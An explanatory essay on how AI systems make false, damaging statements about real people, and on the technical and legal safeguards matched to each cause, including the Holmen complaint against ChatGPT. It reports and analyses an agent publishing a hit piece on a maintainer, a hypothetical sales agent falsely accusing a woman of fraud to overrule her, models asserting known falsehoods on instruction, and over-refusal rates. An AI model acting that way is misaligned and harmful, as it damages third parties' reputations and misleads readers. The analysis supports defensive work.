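# Safeguards against harmful AI statements about named people, matched to their source

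## Three sources of harmful statements about people, and four kinds of defense

AI systems that write text sometimes make false and damaging statements about real, identifiable people, such as that a named person committed a crime or was fired for dishonesty. Defamation law, which protects reputations against false claims, covers many of these statements. They have three main causes. A model can invent a falsehood while answering an ordinary question, a person can tell a model to write one, and an AI system acting on its own can publish one because it helps with a task. Companies, courts and the people who run these systems have four broad kinds of defense, none of which works equally well against all three causes.

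### Models, agents and the people who run them

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, scoring the possible next pieces and choosing one. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, and then refine it by training it on selected examples and rewarding good answers. Unlike a database, the model has no entry for each person that someone could look up and correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that general-purpose systems cannot yet avoid false statements "with very high reliability". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact when nobody asked for a falsehood.

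A model's provider is the company that supplies it, and its operator is the person or organization that configures and runs it for some purpose. They are often different, as when one firm's customer service chatbot runs on another firm's model. Anthropic, which supplies the Claude models, distinguishes in its guidelines between itself, the operators who build on its service, and the end users who type the questions. Open-weight models do not fit this arrangement, because anyone can download and run them and the provider does not see how they are used.

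An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps toward a goal, with little supervision. Software around the model gives it tools, such as a memory, a web browser or an email account. People tend to write that an agent "decided" or "wanted" something. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an experiment with such agents, treats these words as shorthand for observable behavior and makes no claim about inner states, which is the safest way to read them.

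### One false sentence, three origins

Take an imaginary bookkeeper, Ilse Varnholt, who left a shipping firm for a better job. The false sentence is "She was dismissed for fraud."

In one version of the story, the source of the harmful statement is invention. A recruiter asks a chatbot about Varnholt. Her name appeared in the model's training data once or twice, if at all, and the model fills the gap with a phrase that often follows a sudden departure in news stories. The recruiter wants the truth, and nobody at the provider has heard of Varnholt.

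The case becomes an instructed attack if a former business partner of hers with a grudge tells the same chatbot to write five reviews by made-up colleagues, each saying that she was dismissed for fraud, and then posts them.

Or suppose that a software company assigns an agent to win new customers. Varnholt, who now chooses software for her employer, turns its offer down. The agent posts publicly that she was dismissed for fraud, so that her employer will overrule her. Its operator asked for sales and never mentioned her. This is an instrumental attack, meaning a harmful statement that an agent makes on its own initiative because it helps the agent's task.

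Three questions separate the cases.

| Source | Did anyone want the statement made? | Did anyone know it was false? | Who put it before readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | No | Usually nobody | The chatbot, and then anyone who repeats its answer |
| Instructed attack | Yes, the person who gave the instruction | Usually that person | That person, or an agent on their orders |
| Instrumental attack | No person did; the statement served the agent's task | Hard to say | The agent |

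The question about knowledge is the hardest to settle. A man with a grudge may sincerely believe the story he spreads, and with a model it is unclear what knowing would mean. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, defines a "knowing falsehood" as an answer containing a statement that the model believes to be false, but concedes that belief is difficult to establish in general. It is easier when the model has just seen the evidence. If the sales agent had just opened a reference letter saying that Varnholt resigned, and then wrote that she was dismissed, that would be a knowing falsehood. Without such a letter, the label calls for caution because, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), training can condition a model to output a falsehood that has little to do with its beliefs, or can change which answer it treats as right.

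*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly sorts much more severe AI risks, partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the countermeasures differ. Its "misuse" matches the instructed attack and its "mistakes" match invention. The instrumental attack comes closest to "misalignment", in which a system knowingly, in a very broad sense, causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper adds that real cases often mix these areas. Varnholt's could too, if the sales agent attacked her with a story that its model had made up.

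The wording of a harmful statement doesn't reveal its source, since all three sources can produce the same words. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a machine that flips two coins, one to decide whether it will trade on inside information and one to decide whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and keep quiet. The announcement looks deceitful, but nothing in the machine chose silence for its effect on anyone. The paper also compares this to a person reading a misleading script aloud. The listener comes away with a false belief, but the strategy belongs to whoever wrote the script. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of misleading outputs, accordingly lists false claims about the world under both goal-directed deception and deception without a goal.

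The cases differ in the record of how each statement was produced. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes how courts should assign blame when agents cause harm. Judges would use the interaction log, a timestamped trace of prompts, tool calls and approvals, to classify the particular step that caused the harm. The agent's settings also matter. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, and identified the files that hold an agent's personality, recurring tasks and available skills. Varnholt can see only the sentence, not the log or these files.

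She may still have a legal claim. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argues that a model's output can support a defamation claim even though no human meant to say it, because courts have long allowed such claims over human errors in designing or operating machines.

### An agent told to be combative

One kind of case is hard to place in the table. Suppose the software company had given its sales agent a short personality file with instructions to hold strong opinions and never back down. The file contains no names and no instruction to lie, but it would still affect how the agent treats a woman who says no.

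OpenClaw agents load such a file, called SOUL.md, at the start of each session. The agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer in February 2026 had a file that included the line "Don't stand down" but also "Don't be an asshole", according to the copy in the maintainer's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with about 400 sessions each. Four of them differed from a default agent only in the personality file. The one with a "Contrarian" file used 32.7 phrases of disagreement per hundred sentences, compared with 10.8 for the default. Changing the underlying model while keeping the default personality raised the figure less, to between 13.6 and 20.2. The measure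 is crude because it counts words as mild as "but" and "however". Each personality also had only one agent. The experiment shows that a personality file can change an agent's tone considerably, even without instructions about what to say about particular people. It does not show whether a combative tone leads to false accusations.

These cases probably fit best under instrumental attacks, because nobody chose the victim or the claim, although the operator made an attack more likely. The closer a file comes to naming a target, the weaker that reading gets. Yao splits the incident into stages instead of judging it as a whole: the operator delegates a lawful goal, the agent turns criticism into a personal attack, and the agent publishes without review. Under this scheme, a person must confirm any step that affects third parties or has legal consequences, whatever its category. The hard question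 about the file therefore matters much less for prevention than for blame.

### The path of a statement, and where each defense acts

A harmful statement passes through up to five stages. First, a request comes from a person or from an agent's task. Second, the model generates text. Third, the system outputs it to a user or to the next step of an agent's work. Fourth, someone or something publishes it where others can read it. Fifth, it persists. Websites copy it, search engines index it, and other AI systems may later retrieve it as a source. With a chatbot, output and publication can happen at the same moment, because the recruiter who reads the answer is someone other than Varnholt.

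**Grounding and refusal** act on the request and the generation. Grounding makes a model answer from retrieved documents and not only from what it learned in training. Abstention, in which the model says that it does not know instead of guessing, belongs with grounding. In refusal, the model declines a request because of what it asks for, whether or not the model could answer. Grounding depends on the system trying to be accurate and on the documents being true, and even then errors remain. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests that found false content in 58 to 88% of general-purpose models' answers about US federal court cases, and in more than 17% of queries to each of two publishers' specialized legal research tools. The questions differed, so the gap does not cleanly measure what retrieval adds.

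Grounding may even help the former business partner, since accurate dates and job titles make a lie more convincing. Only refusal works against him, and it requires the model to recognize the request as an attack. *AI Deception* (2025) divides remedies the same way, with better calibration and data for hallucination, and adversarial testing and governance for deception. Developers' tests can cover only one side of this divide. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a new open model, includes a check for "private person defamation" in which a user looks for information about a real person. The model refused in the vast majority of cases, and it almost always rejected the premise of a lawsuit that never happened, except in the one low-resource language tested. This is encouraging for the recruiter's case, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to the former business partner,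 because the check did not simulate a user with a grudge.

**Vetting and monitoring of users** starts before any request is made and continues across many requests. The provider restricts who gets access, watches for patterns of abuse and closes accounts. This catches almost nothing in cases of invention, because the recruiter's question is innocent. It can work well against an instructed attack if the company can see how its model is being used. Companies cannot see this with open-weight models, which are no longer weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries helped to write, puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Each company also sees only part of the activity when an operator switches one agent among several companies' models.

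**Permission gates** stop an agent's action until a rule or a person allows it. They suit the instrumental attack best, because the post about Varnholt would wait as a draft. Yao observes that coding agents such as Claude Code can already ask for approval before editing files or running commands, but that these gates address technical risk and may not trigger when an agent is about to publish a factual claim about somebody. A single permission prompt at setup also does little to control an agent that runs for weeks. Gates depend on a reviewer who checks the content, and they offer no protection if that reviewer ordered the attack.

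The last defense is **correction and suppression under law**. A person can demand that a company correct a false statement or suppress it, which means blocking the statement or the name from outputs without changing the model. Either remedy can in principle apply to a statement from any of the three sources, since the demand doesn't depend on what caused the statement. But the victim must first find out about it. The recruiter who reads that Varnholt was dismissed for fraud will most likely just not call her, and she will never learn why. By the time she hears of a published version, there may be copies on sites the provider doesn't control.

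These defenses also differ in who controls them. The provider trains refusals and monitors accounts, the operator sets an agent's permissions, and websites control their own pages. The *Singapore Consensus* companion report on agents concludes that no single actor controls the full stack.

### What organizations do after an incident

Popchanovska and colleagues studied what happens after prevention fails, across AI incidents of every kind, from wrong chatbot answers to deepfakes. They took 9,705 entries from three public incident databases and used one news article for each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted every action the article reported after the incident. It found none for 2,803 entries and sorted 6,893 of the others by type of response, giving each up to five labels from a list of 32.

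Investigation was the most common single type, appearing in 30 to 43% of the classified entries, depending on the database. Action by courts, law enforcement or regulators appeared in 34 to 45%. Restrictions, such as switching off a feature or pausing a system's use in one country, appeared in 20 to 25%, and denial or avoidance in 3 to 4%.

The labels look consistent enough for totals of this size. Two people labeled 300 entries without seeing the model's choices, and the model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other. News coverage is a bigger problem, because the press reports lawsuits but not quiet engineering fixes. It also rarely covers a company that says nothing, so the figure for denial and avoidance is probably too low. Individual labels can also mislead. One entry on ChatGPT's false murder story about a Norwegian man counts as a restriction only because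 the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news tool. The study recorded announced measures as well as completed ones, and it did not test whether any of them reduced harm or prevented the same failure from recurring.

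## Declining to answer: tests of questions about people

There is more data on abstention than on most defenses because it is much easier to measure. Researchers can ask a model questions with known answers and count how often it invents one, but it is hard to measure whether a lawsuit or a policy change made an AI system safer. The best-known test on questions about people is PersonQA, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

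### What PersonQA measures

PersonQA consists of questions and publicly available facts about people. OpenAI (2025) published results for three models in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety test report released with those models in April 2025. The results include accuracy, which is how often a model answered correctly, and the hallucination rate, which is how often it made something up. The two figures do not add up to 100%, and OpenAI does not explain why. The remainder is most likely questions that the model declined to answer.

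| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder, probably declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

These models are now several generations old, but comparing them is still instructive. o3 was newer than o1 and got more answers right, yet it hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. Per hundred questions, o3 gave about 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones than o1. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions that o1 had answered, its additional answers were wrong more often than right. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

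In a blog entry on the system card, the software developer Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the rise deserved dozens of headlines. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how many of the people are famous, or whether any question concerns a crime or a dismissal, so o3's 33% is not the chance that a chatbot will defame someone. The test also needs a published fact to check each answer against, so it is a poor guide to cases like that of Ilse Varnholt, the imaginary bookkeeper, if the right answer to the recruiter's question is that no public information exists.

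### Newer models and newer tests

The hallucination section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different measure for OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then checked whether the new model's reply contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither check counts the answers lost when a model declines, so a model could presumably improve its score by answering less. Another test in the card comes closer to measuring abstention. OpenAI gave each model a task that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the final message disclosed that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's messages left this out ten times as often as Astra's.

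Anthropic's models have not moved steadily toward more abstention. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarizes the company's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview. One test, ECLeKTic, draws its questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for obscure subjects. Asked in 12 languages, Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and was "unsure" on 55.2%, which leaves about a third correct. In July, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, much as o3 had compared with o1 seventeen months earlier, and its net score was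 slightly lower.

A model can also rank high for knowledge but lower for admitting what it doesn't know. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 news article, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which balances recall of facts against invention, but only 15th on the component that measures how often a model answers incorrectly when it could have admitted ignorance.

Unlike PersonQA, that component excludes the questions a model got right and measures what the model did with the rest. Applied to the PersonQA results, this method gives hallucination rates of 30% for o1, 75% for o4-mini and 80% for o3, which moves o3 from second place to last. Hallucination rates from different tests therefore can't be compared without checking what each divides by. None of the newer tests isolates questions about people either, so they are only a rough update to the PersonQA figures.

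### Why obscure people fare worst

Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times in the training data, but most people's birthdays appear once or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this rarity sets a minimum error rate for a base model, one that has finished the first stage of training but has not yet been refined into a chatbot. The proof covers facts that follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model must guess any date it hasn't seen.

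Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next statement will concern somebody new, which here is also about 20%. A base model has learned that sentences of this kind contain a date, so it supplies one for the new person too, and nearly all of these dates will be wrong because only one of the 365 possible dates is correct.

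The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate *s*:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the first correction subtracts about half a percentage point and the second about one and a half, which leaves a floor of roughly 18% before the last correction. With a million examples, the second correction would be nearly 12 points. The usual summary, that 20% of facts seen once means at least 20% errors, is therefore an approximation for very large amounts of text. The paper also describes a procedure whose error rate stays at or just above 20%, so the floor is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

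The last correction, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model's own output and real text fall among the statements to which the model assigns relatively high probability. Ordinary first-stage training pushes δ toward zero, because while these rates differ, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its score on the training objective. A well-trained base model therefore cannot get below the floor by being badly calibrated.

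The unavoidable errors are about people the model has never encountered. The number of people mentioned once matters because it indicates how many such people there are. A model can memorize a single mention, so it need not make errors about the people mentioned once.

The birthday result carries over only partly to accusations. "Why did Varnholt leave the shipping firm?" has many plausible answers, so it somewhat resembles the birthday question. "Was she dismissed for fraud?" has two possible answers, only one of them wrong. The first correction then becomes 2/1 and outweighs the other terms, so this theorem guarantees nothing (the paper treats multiple-choice questions separately). Reasons for leaving a job also follow patterns, unlike birthdays. That may make things worse for Varnholt, since the pattern in news stories favors the damaging guess.

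An earlier version of the bound, by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions put to a model or the option of answering "I don't know". The theory paper *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption about probabilities, one form of that earlier bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of statements missing from it.

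None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, which responds "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would imitate human text poorly. The floor applies to a chatbot before the later stage of training, which can move it a long way from that starting point.

### The signal for a familiar name

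Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains how one chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku, declines to answer questions. The researchers traced how features, patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognizable concepts, strengthen or weaken one another. They found that the model declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active for any question, and the model answers only when something suppresses them. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar names suppress this group. When it is about "Michael Batkin", a name unknown to the model, the familiar-name features stay inactive, and the model replies that it doesn't have the information.

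When the researchers then switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model quite consistently stated that he plays chess.

The same failure can happen without any interference when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. Recognizing the name suppresses the default of declining to answer, and the model produces a plausible answer instead. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers damped them, the model declined to answer. Gemma, a family of open models from Google, has similar internal signals for known and unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" signal can make the model refuse questions about known people, and strengthening the "known" signal can make it invent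 details about unknown ones. These signals already exist in the base model, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

In a base model, complete strangers are most at risk. In a chatbot with this kind of default, a stranger's name should leave the default in place, so the danger moves to people with a faint public record, such as a local official or a witness named in several newspapers. Someone who shares a name with a celebrity would plausibly be exposed too. These people are at risk because the signal responds to the name rather than to whether the model has learned the answer to the particular question. A model may have learned that a man plays basketball but not whether anyone ever sued him.

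The evidence comes from short prompts and a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. So I would treat the mechanism as a good explanation of one common failure, but not a complete account of why chatbots invent things about people.

### A score that rewards "I don't know"

Later training can teach a model to decline, but models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model therefore scores better on average by guessing a random birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, than by declining. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Web search does not remove the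 incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions of each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point and the expected score simplifies to 2*p* − 1. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points and the expected score is 10*p* − 9.

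| Chance of being right | Ordinary scoring | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The rule would have changed the ranking on PersonQA. On accuracy alone, o3 beats o1 by 12 percentage points, but at *t* = 0.5, o1 averages 0.31 points per question, o3 0.26 and o4-mini −0.12. At *t* = 0.9 the averages are −0.97, −2.38 and −3.96, so each model would have scored higher by declining every question. This rescoring is a little unfair, because the models were not told of any penalty and might have declined more often if they had been. Still, it shows that ordinary scoring is far from reflecting what a person would want from a system that makes claims about them.

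The paper's scoring treats all errors alike, and Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to tailor penalties to real-world harm, since the harm depends on the application and the user. That is reasonable for benchmarks, but a confidence threshold of 0.9 seems far too low to me for a statement that someone committed fraud, because it would accept one false accusation for every nine true ones. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as a true answer does good, the threshold should be 0.99.

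Biographies make the problem worse because they contain many claims. If a biography makes ten claims, each 90% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, it has about a 65% chance of containing at least one falsehood. The paper's framework can count a biography with any falsehood as an error, so the model would have to apply the threshold to the whole text and leave out the details to which it assigns the lowest probability.

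The rule also assumes that a model's confidence tracks its accuracy and that its wording reflects its confidence. Base models are often well calibrated, but later training can make them less so. In the cases Anthropic found in Opus 5, the model was uncertain but its wording did not show it. Changing the tests would give developers a reason to fix this, but developers would still have to work out how.

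### Refusing whole classes of question

A blunter policy would refuse all questions about private people on certain topics, such as crimes or dismissals. Its great advantage is that it does not depend on the model's confidence. If a faint memory of Varnholt's name switches off the default and the model is quite sure that her employer dismissed her for fraud, abstention fails, but a rule against discussing private people's dismissals still applies.

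By 2025, OpenAI had a rule of this type for photographs. OpenAI says it trained its reasoning models to refuse any request to identify a person from an image. In straightforward tests, o1, o3 and o4-mini refused every time. With adversarial prompts, o1 refused 77% of the time, o4-mini 88% and o3 95%. A firm rule can evidently work well for requests that are easy to recognize, even if determined users sometimes get around it.

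Factual questions in text are harder to sort. The model must first classify the person as private or public, which requires identifying them, and the familiar-name signal already fails at that step. Whether someone counts as private also depends on the subject of the question. A dentist is a private person for most questions, but not when a patient asks whether the licensing board suspended her. A candidate for a town council may be obscure and still have a conviction that voters are entitled to know about. Court judgments, professional sanctions and company bankruptcies are matters of record, and many of the people in them are not famous. A broad refusal would withhold accurate answers about all of these, most reliably for people about whom little else is easy to find.

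I know of no published measurement of how often models refuse harmless questions about people, but tests of other kinds of requests suggest that the rate can be high. OpenAI tested which requests for images its models would refuse, using prompts that people had selected to be difficult. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised the share of safe outcomes from 96% to 98% but lowered the share of harmless requests that went through from 86% to 55%. More recently, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 news article, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long assignments, where it flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". But safer models don't always refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones.

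On PersonQA, o1 abstained more often than o3 and gave 17 fewer false answers per hundred questions, but also 12 fewer correct ones. I think avoiding the false answers is worth losing the correct ones when the question is about someone's conduct, but not when it is about a senator's birthplace. This suggests using ordinary abstention for most facts, but requiring a model to have a source in its context before it accuses any identifiable person. A web search may provide that source, though systems that search the web make errors of their own.

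A model can also give part of an answer. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as alternatives to a bare "I don't know". The model could tell the recruiter that Varnholt worked at the shipping firm and that it has no information about why she left. This is more useful than a refusal and kinder to Varnholt. "I can't discuss allegations about this person" would protect her from a false statement but imply that there are allegations.

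### When the user wants the falsehood

The discussion so far assumes that the user wants the truth. A recruiter who has heard a rumor and asks why Varnholt was dismissed for fraud still wants the truth, and a model can help by rejecting the question's premise. In the results that hugobowne summarizes, Claude Mythos Preview did this in 80% of deliberately difficult cases, compared with 57% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

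The case of Varnholt's former business partner is different, because a model can write his fake reviews whether it has never heard of Varnholt or has read her reference letter and knows that she resigned. Training against confident falsehoods has to make an exception for requested fiction, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and a fake review looks much like other invented writing.

Better knowledge does not close this gap. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 followed operators' instructions to assert things it knew to be false more often than other recent Claude models did, when it judged the harm to be low. A perfectly calibrated model would have the same weakness, because the threshold *t* applies to a model's beliefs and the partner is not asking for them.

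## Correcting and suppressing a falsehood: the Holmen complaint against ChatGPT

Abstention only helps before a model answers. If a chatbot has already falsely told a recruiter that Ilse Varnholt's employer dismissed her for fraud, she needs a way to make the company behind it correct or suppress the claim. In Europe, she would rely mainly on data protection law. A Norwegian father has been pursuing a complaint against OpenAI under that law since March 2025, and it was still open in October 2026.

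### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is not a public figure and has never faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that he had received 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder their brother. noyb (2025), the Austrian privacy group that represents him, reproduces the answer in its complaint. No such crime took place, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, with an age gap similar to the one in the story.

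These true details would make the story more convincing to a neighbor, but they reveal less about what the model had learned. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, three is an ordinary number of children, and noyb's evidence is a single conversation. The model may have picked up scraps about the family or guessed correctly. The cause is clearer in an older case that heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* recalls, in which ChatGPT described a court reporter as a criminal because it had mixed him up with the cases he wrote about.

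Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got a template reply. On March 20, 2025, noyb took the case to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) until it produced accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

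By then ChatGPT had stopped producing the story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), which announced the complaint, attributes this to a newer version that searches the web when a user asks who somebody is. The old conversation still existed at its permanent link.

An outsider cannot easily confirm that a falsehood is gone, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model includes the falsehood in 1% of its answers, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 answers in a row will omit it (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So Holmen would need roughly 300 answers without the falsehood to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, and that result would apply only to one wording of the question and one version of the model.

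### The wrong birth date

noyb had already complained about ChatGPT in April 2024, in Austria, on behalf of a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong. He had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data. It could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but by noyb's account at the time, it could not do this without also blocking everything else about him.

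A wrong birthday is trivial compared with a false accusation of murder, but it is a clearer test of the right to correction because there is one right answer and the man supplied it. If a company can't correct even a birthday, the right will do little for people whose complaints are harder to settle.

OpenAI's tools have improved since. In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy regulator and three provincial ones finished a joint investigation of ChatGPT and found that OpenAI had not given everyone an easy and effective way to access, correct or delete their information. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* describes a newer tool that keeps specific personal details about a public figure out of the model's outputs while leaving other information available. With this tool, the man with the wrong birthday probably would not have faced the choice he did in 2024.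 The regulators describe the tool only for public figures, which Holmen and Varnholt are not.

### What European law lets a person demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in the EU and Norway. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to use the data.

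The accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d) requires a controller to keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. This duty applies before anybody complains. In Holmen's case, noyb alleges only a breach of this duty. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb argues that a company can't escape a legal duty by announcing that it doesn't comply. In its preliminary views of May 2024, a task force of European regulators concluded that such warnings are useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule.

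OpenAI could still base an argument on the word "reasonable", though a weak one. What counts as accurate depends partly on the purpose of the processing, and OpenAI could say that its model's purpose is to produce probable text. But people use ChatGPT to look things up, and the argument is even weaker now that it searches the web for them.

Article 16, the right to rectification, lets a person demand that the controller correct inaccurate data about them, and the controller must normally respond within a month. This right was written for records, such as a bank's file with the wrong address, but a language model contains no such record of Holmen.

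**Article 17 (erasure)** lets a person demand deletion of their data on certain grounds, for example that the controller used it unlawfully or no longer needs it. The exceptions include one for freedom of expression and information.

Companies often train models on personal data without consent, relying instead on a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Article 21 lets a person object for reasons connected with their situation, and the company must then stop using their data unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests.

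A complaint that began in the Netherlands shows how an objection works in practice. In June 2023, a person asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data in its training sets, and later objected to the training. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said it has no index linking training text to particular people. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this will not find every mention of a person. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. In response to the objection, it promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The commission closed the file in May 2025 after the complainant did not reply to its last inquiry.

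That took almost two years, and the promise did not change any existing model. It also depended on an identifier unique to one person, such as an email address, whereas people often share a name.

All four rights apply only if the false statement is personal data. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, which Jansen wrote with Per Meyerdierks in October 2026, treats this as the harder question and argues that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Under that test, the law might not cover a comic poem in which Holmen robs a bank, but it should cover the murder story, which reads like a summary of news reports, with dates, ages and a prison sentence.

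Data protection law has one clear advantage for Holmen over a defamation suit. Its accuracy rule applies even if nobody else has read the statement, while defamation normally requires that somebody else has. Holmen found the story himself, and noyb describes the damage to his reputation as something that could happen if the story spread.

### Who decides, and when

noyb went to Norway on purpose. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in Europe answers mainly to the regulator of that country for processing that affects people in several countries. OpenAI's base is in Dublin. In its complaint, noyb calls that office probably "pro forma", with a small staff mostly in sales, and argues that the American company makes the real decisions about the model. It named only the American company as respondent and claimed that Norway was therefore competent.

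This did not work for long. noyb's case log includes a June 30, 2025, update from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, by then the lead authority. Jansen and Meyerdierks reported in October 2026 that the commission was handling the case.

An Italian case has since made noyb's argument harder to sustain. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the wrong authority had made it. Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, during the Italian proceedings, and the judge held that Italy should then have handed them over to Ireland. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the judge found no legal basis for this distinction.

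The judgment leaves open whether OpenAI broke the rules, because the judge did not examine the other grounds of appeal. The Garante had accused OpenAI of training models before identifying a legal basis, informing people poorly, failing to report a data breach and not checking users' ages. It did not penalise OpenAI for inaccuracy, so its decision would not have settled the issue Holmen raised even if the court had upheld it. The Garante has removed the text of the decision from its website and says the removal is temporary.

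The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final enforcement decision in Europe on the launch of generative AI. It also credits regulators with changes they achieved without fines. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. Such pressure has so far done more than any ruling for people in Holmen's position, but it improves the service in general, while Holmen wants an order that deals with his own case.

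### Does the model contain the falsehood?

noyb wants OpenAI to change the model, and not only what users see. Whether the law supports this depends partly on whether the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, contain personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that the weights of a language model do not contain personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into fragments and records statistical relations between them, so no weight or group of weights holds information about an identifiable person. Under this view, a person's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. Holmen could still demand that ChatGPT stop calling him a murderer, but he could not demand that the model's weights be changed.

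In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that regulators must decide model by model whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract the training data about a person from it, and very unlikely that ordinary queries would bring out such data, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

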